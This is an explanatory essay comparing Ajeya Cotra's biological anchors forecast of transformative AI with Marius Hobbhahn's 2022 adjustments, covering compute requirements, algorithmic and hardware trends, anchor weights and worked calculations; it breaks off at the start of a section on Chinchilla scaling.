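# Marius Hobbhahn's case that the Bio Anchors model puts transformative AI too late

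## How does the Bio Anchors model arrive at a date?

Transformative AI (TAI), a common target for forecasters, means AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can directly measure how close present systems are to TAI, but the compute used to train an AI model is easier to count. The biological anchors model, usually shortened to Bio Anchors, uses facts about brains, genomes and evolution to roughly estimate how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, training TAI would take. It then extrapolates prices, budgets and research progress to find the year in which somebody could pay for them.

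Ajeya Cotra developed the model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives a median of about 2050 for transformative AI (TAI). On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, called it the forecast he found most informative, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Later that year Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to head the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept her structure, changed several inputs and got a median of about 2036.

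Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the compute to train a transformative model, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. A transformative model is a single model that would have TAI's effect once many copies of it were running. Cotra pictured that effect as a tenfold increase in world economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. Developers might not carry out the training run as soon as one of them can afford it, and the economy might take longer still to change. According to a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances of TAI in the near term, when regulation and other bottlenecks could cause delay. She expected it to understate the chances in later decades, because researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

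### How much compute would training take?

The model starts with the human brain, which Cotra estimated performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This estimate is based on the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, which each fire between once every ten seconds and twice a second. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

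That factor of ten is Cotra's judgement. Human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she cites a brief comparison by her adviser Paul Christiano that found them ten to a thousand times worse on energy use. But a model needs only economically useful skills, while animals evolved to survive. Because computers can run a model faster or slower than real time, she counted FLOP per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words of text.

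Four of the six anchors then use one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P⁰·⁸)

F is FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The part in brackets is the number of data points the model needs, where K is a constant of about 1,700. The exponent of 0.8 means that a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. Cotra calculated P from F for all of these anchors except the genome anchor. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. For F = 10¹⁶, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

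H is the effective horizon length, which is how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word. OpenAI's system reached strong play in the strategy game Dota, where a match lasts some 20 minutes, with a horizon of about two minutes.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a model that took over whole occupations, or most of scientific research, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training is far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading. Developers would therefore probably have to train a model to be a good learner. Our ancestors became good learners through evolution, which gave feedback once a generation,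 after months or years.

There are ways around this. Human raters can reward behaviour whose benefits come only later, and a long argument may break into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Several researchers also told Cotra they found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would make up most of the training computation. A toy calculation by Cotra shows how much the effective horizon depends on the way training data is divided among skills. It gives a fixed share of the data to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

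She therefore split the range into a short horizon anchor (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds), a medium one (up to a million seconds, or about 12 days) and a long one (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). Putting central values into the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP for the medium horizon, about seven times her median of 3 × 10³⁴. She multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of such a product can differ from the product of the central values.

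The genome anchor uses the same formula and the same computing speed for the model, with a horizon of one to 32 years, but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By the same logic, a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do should have cost only two or three million dollars to train in 2020, but nobody had produced one.

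The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, because AI models need far more data than people do and because infants start with help from evolution. She then ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and gave less probability to values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. If so little compute were enough, she argued, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She applied this correction to every anchor, and it moved the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

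For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation done by nervous systems in our ancestors' populations since the first neurons. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, with 10²¹ individuals alive at a time, each doing 10⁴ FLOP per second. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
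| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's computing speed | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computing speed, size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's computing speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's computing speed, generation times | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
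| More than any anchor | None | None | 10% |

The table uses Cotra's own figures. Epoch AI's guide swaps the short and long horizon weights, and two of its medians are off by a factor of ten. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, guided by two broader estimates. She put an 80% chance on the compute in the long horizon anchor, or less, being enough for TAI, and a 90% chance on the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, being enough. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century, which she called a somewhat conservative assumption.

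### When could someone pay for it?

The amount of computation a developer can afford is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, multiplied by the number of dollars. Cotra put the first figure, called price-performance, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and admitted that this was optimistic even for an efficient training run. She assumed it would double every 2.5 years and level off after growing by about six orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares these trends with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. It quotes Cotra's warning that the hardware forecast was the one "most likely to be knowably mistaken", fairly solid to about 2040 and unclear after that.

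Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, compared with roughly $1 million for AlphaStar. She then assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, with that GDP growing by 3% a year. She based this cap on what governments had spent on projects such as the Manhattan Project. In her fuller version, the doubling slows as spending nears the cap, so Hadshar uses 2.5 years as a single doubling time for the whole period.

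Better training methods also reduce the compute required. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, with the requirement halving every 3.5 years under the lifetime anchor, every three years under the short horizon and genome anchors, and every two years under the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, quotes her reasons. Researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet test improvements on a transformative task, and such a task may need progress on several problems at once. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

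Each anchor also has a cap on how much algorithmic progress can ever reduce its 2020 compute requirement. Cotra set the cap at two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short horizon anchors, three for genome and medium horizon, four for long horizon and five for evolution. In another passage that Hadshar reproduces, she reasoned that if training TAI already takes little compute, there is less left to save.

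### One anchor worked through

The calculation below is a simplification made for this text. It uses the medium horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, treats every input as certain and counts the two-year halvings from 2020. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches the cap of 1% of US GDP, which was $21 trillion in 2020.

| Start of year | Required FLOP | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP |
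|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.3 × 10³³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9.4 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2043 | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | $414 billion | 2.4 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the requirement is about seven orders of magnitude above affordable compute. Algorithmic progress hits its ceiling around 2040, spending reaches its cap in 2042, and affordable compute overtakes the requirement during 2043. By then only cheaper hardware and economic growth are still increasing affordable compute, by a combined 36% or so a year. At that pace, a requirement ten times as large would delay the date by seven or eight years, which is why disputes over its size matter so much.

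Cotra's full model makes this comparison for the whole weighted distribution of requirements and calculates the share that a developer could afford each year. Only the requirement is a distribution; the price, spending and halving trends are single values. The model reaches 50% later than 2043 because every anchor spreads over many orders of magnitude, and the expensive ends of the short horizon and genome anchors are still unaffordable in that year. If the three anchors cheaper than medium horizon were fully affordable by then, their 35% of the weight and the 15% from half of the medium horizon anchor would add up to 50%. According to Epoch AI, the full calculation gives a 10% chance that the compute is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the middle date to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

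## Which assumptions did Hobbhahn change, and why?

Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) would have been an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI. The prize came from the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. He says he collected his disagreements with Cotra before adapting her model, and that he would have argued for later dates if those disagreements had implied them.

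Hobbhahn tried to change as few inputs as possible. In his three main changes, he assumed that a transformative model needs less computing speed than a brain, assumed faster algorithmic progress, and gave some anchors new weights. Higher spending is not one of the main changes, and he kept Cotra's estimate of the brain's own computing speed. The post gives each disagreement a short paragraph and leaves the longer arguments and some smaller changes to a linked document and spreadsheets.

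| Input | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's computing speed compared with a brain's, in OOMs (median) | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Years for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Years for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
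| Weight on short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Weight on long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Remainder: more than any anchor | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The "independent impression" is Hobbhahn's personal forecast. He adjusted its inputs by hand to allow for wars, pandemics, economic crises and other things the model leaves out. He advised readers to mostly ignore the forecast's anchor weights.

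### A model that computes less than a brain

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra gave rough estimates for the two guesses behind her factor of ten. The model's narrower range of skills might lower the estimate by one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. Eyes, for example, have better resolution than cameras and take less energy to make.

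Hobbhahn puts the median at about a third of the brain's speed, and at a tenth in his aggressive version. He argues that the brain evolved under limits that AI developers do not face. People have little data to learn from and cannot split their learning among many copies of themselves, as a neural network can during training. He thinks the brain probably grew larger than it otherwise needed to be, to make up for the shortage of data.

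Lowering this input, F, reduces training compute in Cotra's formula both directly and indirectly, because a model with a lower F has fewer parameters and so needs fewer data points. For the three horizon anchors, training compute therefore varies with F¹·⁸. Lowering F by 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, or about 500-fold. In the aggressive version, the reduction is about 4,000-fold. The other changes in the table affect only the weights or the trends after 2020, not the 2020 requirements of these anchors.

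The argument about data is hard to assess because Cotra's formula already gives the model far more data than a person gets. With her central parameter count, the formula requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, whereas a 32-year-old has lived for only about a billion seconds. If more data can make up for smaller size, the model could be much smaller than a brain. But Cotra told Filan that machine learning models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. On her view, the extra data may only make up for slower learning and not allow a smaller model.

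The energy argument is the weaker part of Hobbhahn's case, as he partly concedes. A tight energy budget could equally have made the brain very efficient, which would make it hard for a developer to match the brain with less computation. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* makes this argument and predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will use compute and data much as brains do and will need something like a human upbringing.

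If Cotra is right that human designs fall two orders of magnitude short of nature's, Hobbhahn's median implies that a system as well designed as the brain could be transformative with about 1/300 of the brain's computation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a general argument about biological limits. But Cotra's figure is hardly more certain, because she gave the brain estimate itself a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty, more than the distance between her median and his.

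### Faster algorithmic progress

Hobbhahn's best guess is that better methods halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, whereas Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5 years. The fast end of his range matches the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, so he has removed most of the allowance Cotra made for the difference between a benchmark and a transformative task. His aggressive version assumes a halving every 1 to 1.3 years, which is faster than Hernandez and Brown measured.

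The rest of Cotra's evidence, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, is compatible with both Cotra's and Hobbhahn's estimates. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a wider range of fields, and Christiano took it to imply halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hobbhahn's best guess is in the faster half of that range, while Cotra's values run from the middle of it to more than 36 months.

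One of Hobbhahn's reasons for assuming a faster rate of progress is that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, seem to have improved faster than the vision models in Cotra's main source. This only partly answers Cotra's worry that researchers make quick progress on whatever they can measure, because text prediction is measurable too. The answer is stronger if text prediction makes up most of a transformative model's training, since the benchmark and the real task would then be largely the same. Anyone who expects short horizons to be enough therefore has more reason to accept Hobbhahn's faster rate.

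He also counts what he calls "software for hardware": specialised chips such as Google's TPUs, the compilers that translate code for them, and libraries such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed. He is right that Cotra's main source, Hernandez and Brown, misses much of this. They counted the operations needed to reach a fixed result, so software that lets a chip perform more operations per second would not change their figure. But Cotra's model may already include part of the gain, because her starting figure for price-performance was optimistic and better software would partly bring real training runs up to it.

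Hobbhahn's remaining reason is that AI helps to improve AI. His examples from 2022 were modest: faster matrix multiplication, automated prompt writing and narrow tools that assist researchers. A fixed halving time represents this poorly, because the effect should grow as the tools improve. Hobbhahn thought the trends should ideally be distributions that change over time, but he kept Cotra's single values and warned that they make the model overconfident.

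Cotra told Filan that algorithmic progress was probably the worst of her estimates outside the anchors, and that she had "basically made up" the ceilings on it. She thought the ceilings mattered less than the rate, because they would take effect only after 2060. A faster rate makes them take effect sooner. For the medium horizon anchor, simple halvings from 2020 reach the ceiling in 2040 at Cotra's pace and between 2033 and 2036 at Hobbhahn's. His table has no row for the ceilings. If he kept hers, faster progress brings the savings forward without making them larger in the end.

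### Less weight on evolution and the genome

Hobbhahn cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%. He moved the freed 16 percentage points to four other anchors, adding five to lifetime, five to medium horizon, four to short horizon and two to long horizon.

Hobbhahn gives two reasons for doubting that developers would need as much compute as evolution did. Training by gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error, is much more efficient than random mutation and selection. Developers can also build human knowledge into a system and skip much of what evolution had to discover.

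Most other critics of this anchor think it is too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects their objections and how large a correction each would imply. Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems, but Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere point out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment. The computation this adds depends on how detailed the simulation is. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with the anchor's 10⁴¹. A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

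Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy instead, starting from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit of information. After allowing for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for the energy that evolution never used, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with the energy efficiency of human brains and bodies and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Erdil also considered a selection effect, since the question of how hard it was to evolve intelligence can only be asked on planets where it happened. He thought this might add anywhere from zero to six orders of magnitude.

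These corrections would barely change the model's dates, because they raise a requirement that is already out of reach. With Cotra's inputs, a developer in 2100 could afford roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, and the evolution anchor's median would still be 10³⁶ FLOP after all the algorithmic progress she allows. Lin has an objection that is more relevant to Hobbhahn's question of how likely it is that developers would need that much compute. Evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the neural networks of 2020 offer, including brains with complicated feedback and a structure that changes over a lifetime. If general intelligence depends on such features, efficient training of a fixed design may not find it.

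Hobbhahn's new weights are a little odd because he left 10% on the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any anchor implies, but only 3% on the possibility that it needs about as much as evolution used.

Hobbhahn objects to the genome anchor because he thinks bytes of DNA do not plausibly translate into parameters of a neural network. Cotra had similar doubts. She described the anchor to Filan as a halfway point between the lifetime and evolution anchors, in which developers search, more efficiently than evolution did, for something as compact as a genome that then grows into a learner. Attempts at this kind of two-step learning had not worked well. The alternative, a single model with very few parameters and a lot of computation, also seemed weird to her. In the anchor's favor, people do develop from a compact genome, so something of the kind is possible. Hobbhahn's cut to the anchor's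 weight matters less than its size suggests, because the anchor's median lies between those of the short and medium horizon anchors, which took over part of that weight.

Reweighting the anchors seems to move the middle of the forecast only slightly. Cotra tried weighting all the anchors equally, and also weighting the three horizon anchors equally and dropping the rest. Both versions gave roughly the same chance of TAI within 30 years as her own weights. Weighting all the anchors equally did noticeably change the chance of TAI within five or ten years. Doubling the lifetime anchor's weight, as Hobbhahn did, should therefore matter mainly for very early dates.

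Hobbhahn's best guess keeps nearly the same balance between short and long horizons as Cotra's. The short, medium and long anchors have weights of 24, 35 and 17, against her 20, 30 and 15, so the short horizon's share of the three rises from 31% to 32%. In the aggressive version, with weights of 40, 20 and 10, it is 57%. Hobbhahn was not sure that horizon length captures what matters but had no better concept to offer, and he listed it among the things he had not modelled.

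### Could nearly current compute be enough?

Cotra told Filan that she discounted requirements below 10²⁷ FLOP because she treated markets as roughly efficient. If the training run cost $1 million, she thought someone would very likely have done it already. At $30 billion she was indifferent, and the discount shrank steadily between the two. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance. She agreed that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely.

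Hobbhahn thinks the discount is too severe. He thinks a model like "GPT-5 or Gato 3" could be transformative, although this is not his median case. Both models were hypothetical when he wrote. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, used a single network to chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. In the aggressive version, he gives about a 15% chance that enough compute would be available before 2025, which would require little more than scaling up transformers by another order of magnitude.

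Cotra's argument is strongest for amounts of compute that developers had already used. According to Epoch AI, Google trained its language model PaLM, released in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM therefore left untested the range from there to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than two orders of magnitude. In discounting that range, Cotra assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity and paid for it, which Hobbhahn had some reason to doubt. His table does not show whether, or how far, he softened the discount. The visible change in this direction is the extra weight he put on the lifetime anchor.

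He also says he became less sceptical of early dates because AI seemed to be moving faster than he had anticipated, and because people who worked on it full time seemed to expect TAI sooner. The second reason is weak evidence, since people who expect TAI soon are more likely to choose such work.

### Slower hardware, and a retraction

Hobbhahn made one change that moves the forecast date for transformative AI later. He expected the price-performance of graphics chips to double every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5. The effect is small. In 2036, a dollar would buy 53 times as much computation as in 2020 at his rate, and 84 times as much at Cotra's.

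In December 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he had probably been wrong. His estimate had relied on chips' performance in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. Developers normally train AI in less precise formats with fewer bits, and on tensor cores, the parts of a chip designed to multiply matrices. Once he took these into account, he found that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He cited research he had done with Epoch AI.

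Later data also fit Cotra's rate better than his. Astral Codex Ten concludes that her forecast for FLOP per dollar was "pretty close", based on a comparison by John Crox that used Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. The chips themselves may still have improved faster, because a better chip can also cost more.

Cotra's longer-term hardware forecast was more of a guess. Computing had improved by about 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she assumed half as much for the next 80. Lower precision does not remove the reason to expect a slowdown, because developers can only reduce the number of bits in each number so far.

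The retraction also affects Hobbhahn's case for faster algorithms. He had counted specialised chips as part of "software for hardware", a gain he thought Cotra's algorithmic estimate left out. A hardware trend that includes tensor cores already contains some of that gain, so adopting this faster trend means crediting less of the gain to algorithms.

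## How far do the changes move the date, and how does Cotra's own revision differ?

Hobbhahn's best guess brings the median forward by 16 years, from about 2052 to about 2036. The table gives the percentiles from *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. The 10th percentile, for example, is the year by which there is a 10% chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model.

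| Percentile | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, independent impression | Cotra (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | before 2025 | 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 75th | 2038 | 2052 | 2058 | 2085 |

Hobbhahn's changes move the later percentiles most. His best guess puts the 10th percentile seven years earlier than Cotra's model does, and the 75th percentile 33 years earlier. In the later decades of her model, spending and algorithms have reached their limits and affordable compute grows slowly, so lowering the compute requirement brings the date forward by many years.

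Hobbhahn guessed that engineering and training the model would take another zero to four years, including the time before it affected the economy. He expected AI to become dangerous before it became transformative, and would not have been very surprised if AI systems could do more than $100 billion of damage by 2033.

Hobbhahn's personal median is five years later than his model's, mainly because he allowed for wars, crises and other disruptions, which would mostly cause delay. He also found arguments for both very short and much longer timelines convincing, and had no good way to choose between them. He called his personal view much more uncertain than the other estimates, but its 10th and 75th percentiles are 30 years apart, only slightly more than the 27 years in his best guess. Both ranges are far narrower than Cotra's, which is 53 years.

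Part of the extra width comes from Hobbhahn's correction for the overconfidence that fixed growth rates cause. Errors in a growth rate compound. Over 20 years, hardware price-performance improves about 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years, but only about 100-fold if it doubles every three.

Hadshar shows how much can depend on these trends. She kept Cotra's compute requirements but took the other inputs from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, in the 2022 tournament. Their median forecasts implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. These inputs moved the model's median to about 2090, with spending making the biggest difference. But Hadshar also points out that even these slow trends are compatible with very short timelines if the compute requirement is low enough.

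### One change at a time

The medium horizon example shows which of Hobbhahn's changes matters most. With Cotra's inputs, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and becomes affordable during 2043. The table repeats this simplified calculation with Hobbhahn's inputs, assuming that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 1.45 years, the middle of his range. Spending follows Cotra's path throughout, and algorithmic progress can still reduce the requirement by at most three orders of magnitude.

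| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the compute becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Model's computing speed 1.5 OOMs lower | 2035 |
| Requirement halves every 1.45 years, not every 2 | 2043 |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.8 years, not every 2.5 | 2046 |
| Lower speed and faster halving | 2033 |
| All three | 2034 |

Lowering the computing speed accounts for most of the shift. It reduces the 2020 requirement about 500-fold, to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, but moves the date only about eight years earlier, because until 2040 the three trends together close the gap by a factor of 2.6 a year anyway.

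No increase in the rate of algorithmic progress would move the date by itself, because the model limits how far that progress can reduce the compute requirement. At both Cotra's rate and Hobbhahn's, the requirement reaches that limit before 2043, and after that only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can close the gap. Without the limit, the compute would become affordable in 2041 at Cotra's rate and in 2039 at Hobbhahn's.

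Once the model is smaller, faster algorithmic progress moves the date about two years earlier, because the compute becomes affordable before progress reaches its ceiling. Whether Hobbhahn kept Cotra's ceilings therefore hardly matters in this example. With all three changes, the date is the start of 2034, some months before algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed by the full three orders of magnitude. Any halving time between 1.3 and 1.6 years gives a date within eight months of the start of 2034.

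The hardware change, which Hobbhahn later retracted, also has little effect. It delays the date by only about five months with his other inputs, though by more than two years with Cotra's. Nearly all of the shift in this example therefore comes from his claim that a transformative model can do less computation than a brain, the change with the least direct evidence.

The changes move the full model's date by 16 years but the example's by only ten. One reason is that Hobbhahn's dates fall in a period when budgets are still doubling every two years. A compute requirement ten times as large would take about four more years to become affordable in the mid-2030s, compared with seven or eight in the mid-2040s. The high requirements in the distribution therefore delay his median less than Cotra's.

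His new weights probably contribute little, because the three anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35% in both his best guess and Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten says more broadly that dropping every anchor except the medium one barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. That may slightly understate the effect, since in the simplified calculation the medium anchor alone would reach 50% in 2043, nine years before the full model does. Some of that gap arises because the simplification lets spending double at full speed until it hits the cap.

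### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra had already revised her forecast before Hobbhahn published his. In August 2022 she gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given it a 15% chance of arriving by 2036.

Cotra's most important reason for her revision was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research. If people would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to about one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating them all, so the first transformative model could be smaller and could learn from shorter tasks.

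This also weakened her main argument for long horizons, which was that models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that training this ability now took less compute. But a coding model might speed up AI research enormously without it, by doing work close to what it saw in training. Programming also has unusually good training data, because code is plentiful and a program shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a published biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment.

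Cotra therefore added a "GPT-N" anchor, which estimates the compute needed to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, whereas her short horizon anchor had centred on 32 seconds. She allowed for further training beyond text prediction, but assumed it would take little compute by comparison.

She also corrected her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar, which she now thought was nearly ten times too low. Hadshar reports that Cotra had based it on a 2018 chip, whose successor offered two to three times as much computation for the money. Large companies also paid only between a third and half of the rental price she had used. Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, where she had assumed a third.

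The table below applies the simplified calculation to these changes, using Cotra's original growth rates. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the medium horizon requirement is divided by 1,000 for a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, and by a further 32 for GPT-N. Both cases use the three-year halving time that Cotra gave short horizons. The scaled requirements are not the medians of her full distributions.

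| Horizon, in subjective seconds | 2020 requirement, in FLOP | Affordable at her 2020 price | Affordable at ten times the FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (medium horizon) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2043 | 2039 |
| 32 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2036 | 2034 |
| 1 (GPT-N) | 9 × 10²⁹ | 2032 | 2030 |

The price correction moves the date by two to four years in each row. Making the medium horizon 1,000 times shorter moves it by five to seven years, which helps explain why Cotra's view of what counts as transformative mattered so much.

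Cotra also revised her forecast because she thought spending and research should respond to AI progress. In her 2020 model, both trends continued at rates set in advance, regardless of what AI could do. She now expected profitable products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and early AI systems to do some of the research themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson that accounts for AI speeding up its own development moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra gave less weight to the fact that deep learning had not stalled since 2020 and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

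Cotra also had reasons to expect later dates, though she found them much weaker overall. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. A fall in technology shares had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 look less likely. And new research suggested that large models needed more data than she had assumed.

One objection to her revision was that AI research may not be limited by human labour. Much of the surprising benchmark progress had come from applying familiar methods with a great deal of compute, and replacing the researchers would not make the computers faster. If experiments are the bottleneck, a model that automates the researchers' work would speed up the field much less than Cotra supposed, so a model that met her lower bar would not be transformative.

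Other readers questioned the shape of her forecast, which implies that the chance of TAI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that a spending boom raises the odds quickly while it lasts, and that developers already spending tens of billions on a model would struggle to keep increasing their budgets. That explains why the rise would slow at some point, but not why it would slow so abruptly in 2040. Averaging over different possible dates for the slowdown would give a smoother curve.

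### Two routes to an earlier date

Cotra and Hobbhahn shortened the forecast in different ways. Cotra lowered the level of capability a model needs to be transformative and the length of the tasks it must learn from. Hobbhahn kept nearly the same balance of horizons in his best guess but lowered the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The two approaches have similar effects in the simplified calculation, where the medium horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2035 if running the model takes 1.5 OOMs less compute than Cotra assumed, and in 2036 if the horizon is 1,000 times shorter.

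Their medians are also closer than the dates suggest, because Cotra's 2040 is for the arrival of TAI and Hobbhahn's 2036 is for when the compute for it becomes affordable. Adding his lag of zero to four years gives 2036 to 2040, and his personal median of 2041 is a year later than hers. They differ more on how likely a late arrival is. Cotra's revised forecast gives a 40% chance that TAI arrives after 2050, while Hobbhahn's best guess gives only a 25% chance that the compute becomes affordable after 2052.

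Hobbhahn says his disagreements still apply to Cotra's revision. He is mostly right, because none of her reasons addresses the argument that the brain is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs, or the weights on the genome and evolution anchors. But their changes partly overlap. Cotra also expected a smaller model, although her reason was that its task would be easier. And the better use of chips in her price correction is one of the gains he meant by "software for hardware".

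Accepting both sets of changes in full makes the compute affordable in 2025 under the simplified calculation. This combines a horizon 1,000 times shorter with a compute requirement that is also 500 times lower and falls at Hobbhahn's rate, and it uses Cotra's corrected price for compute. AI had not transformed the economy by late 2026, but Hobbhahn's lag of up to four years still leaves time for that. If it does not happen, at least one of the cuts is too large, or the two partly count the same saving twice.

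### Does needing more data make TAI later?

In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained a language model called Chinchilla and found that, to get the most from a fixed amount of compute, data should grow in proportion to parameters. A model ten times as large should therefore get ten times the data, whereas Cotra's formula gives it six times.

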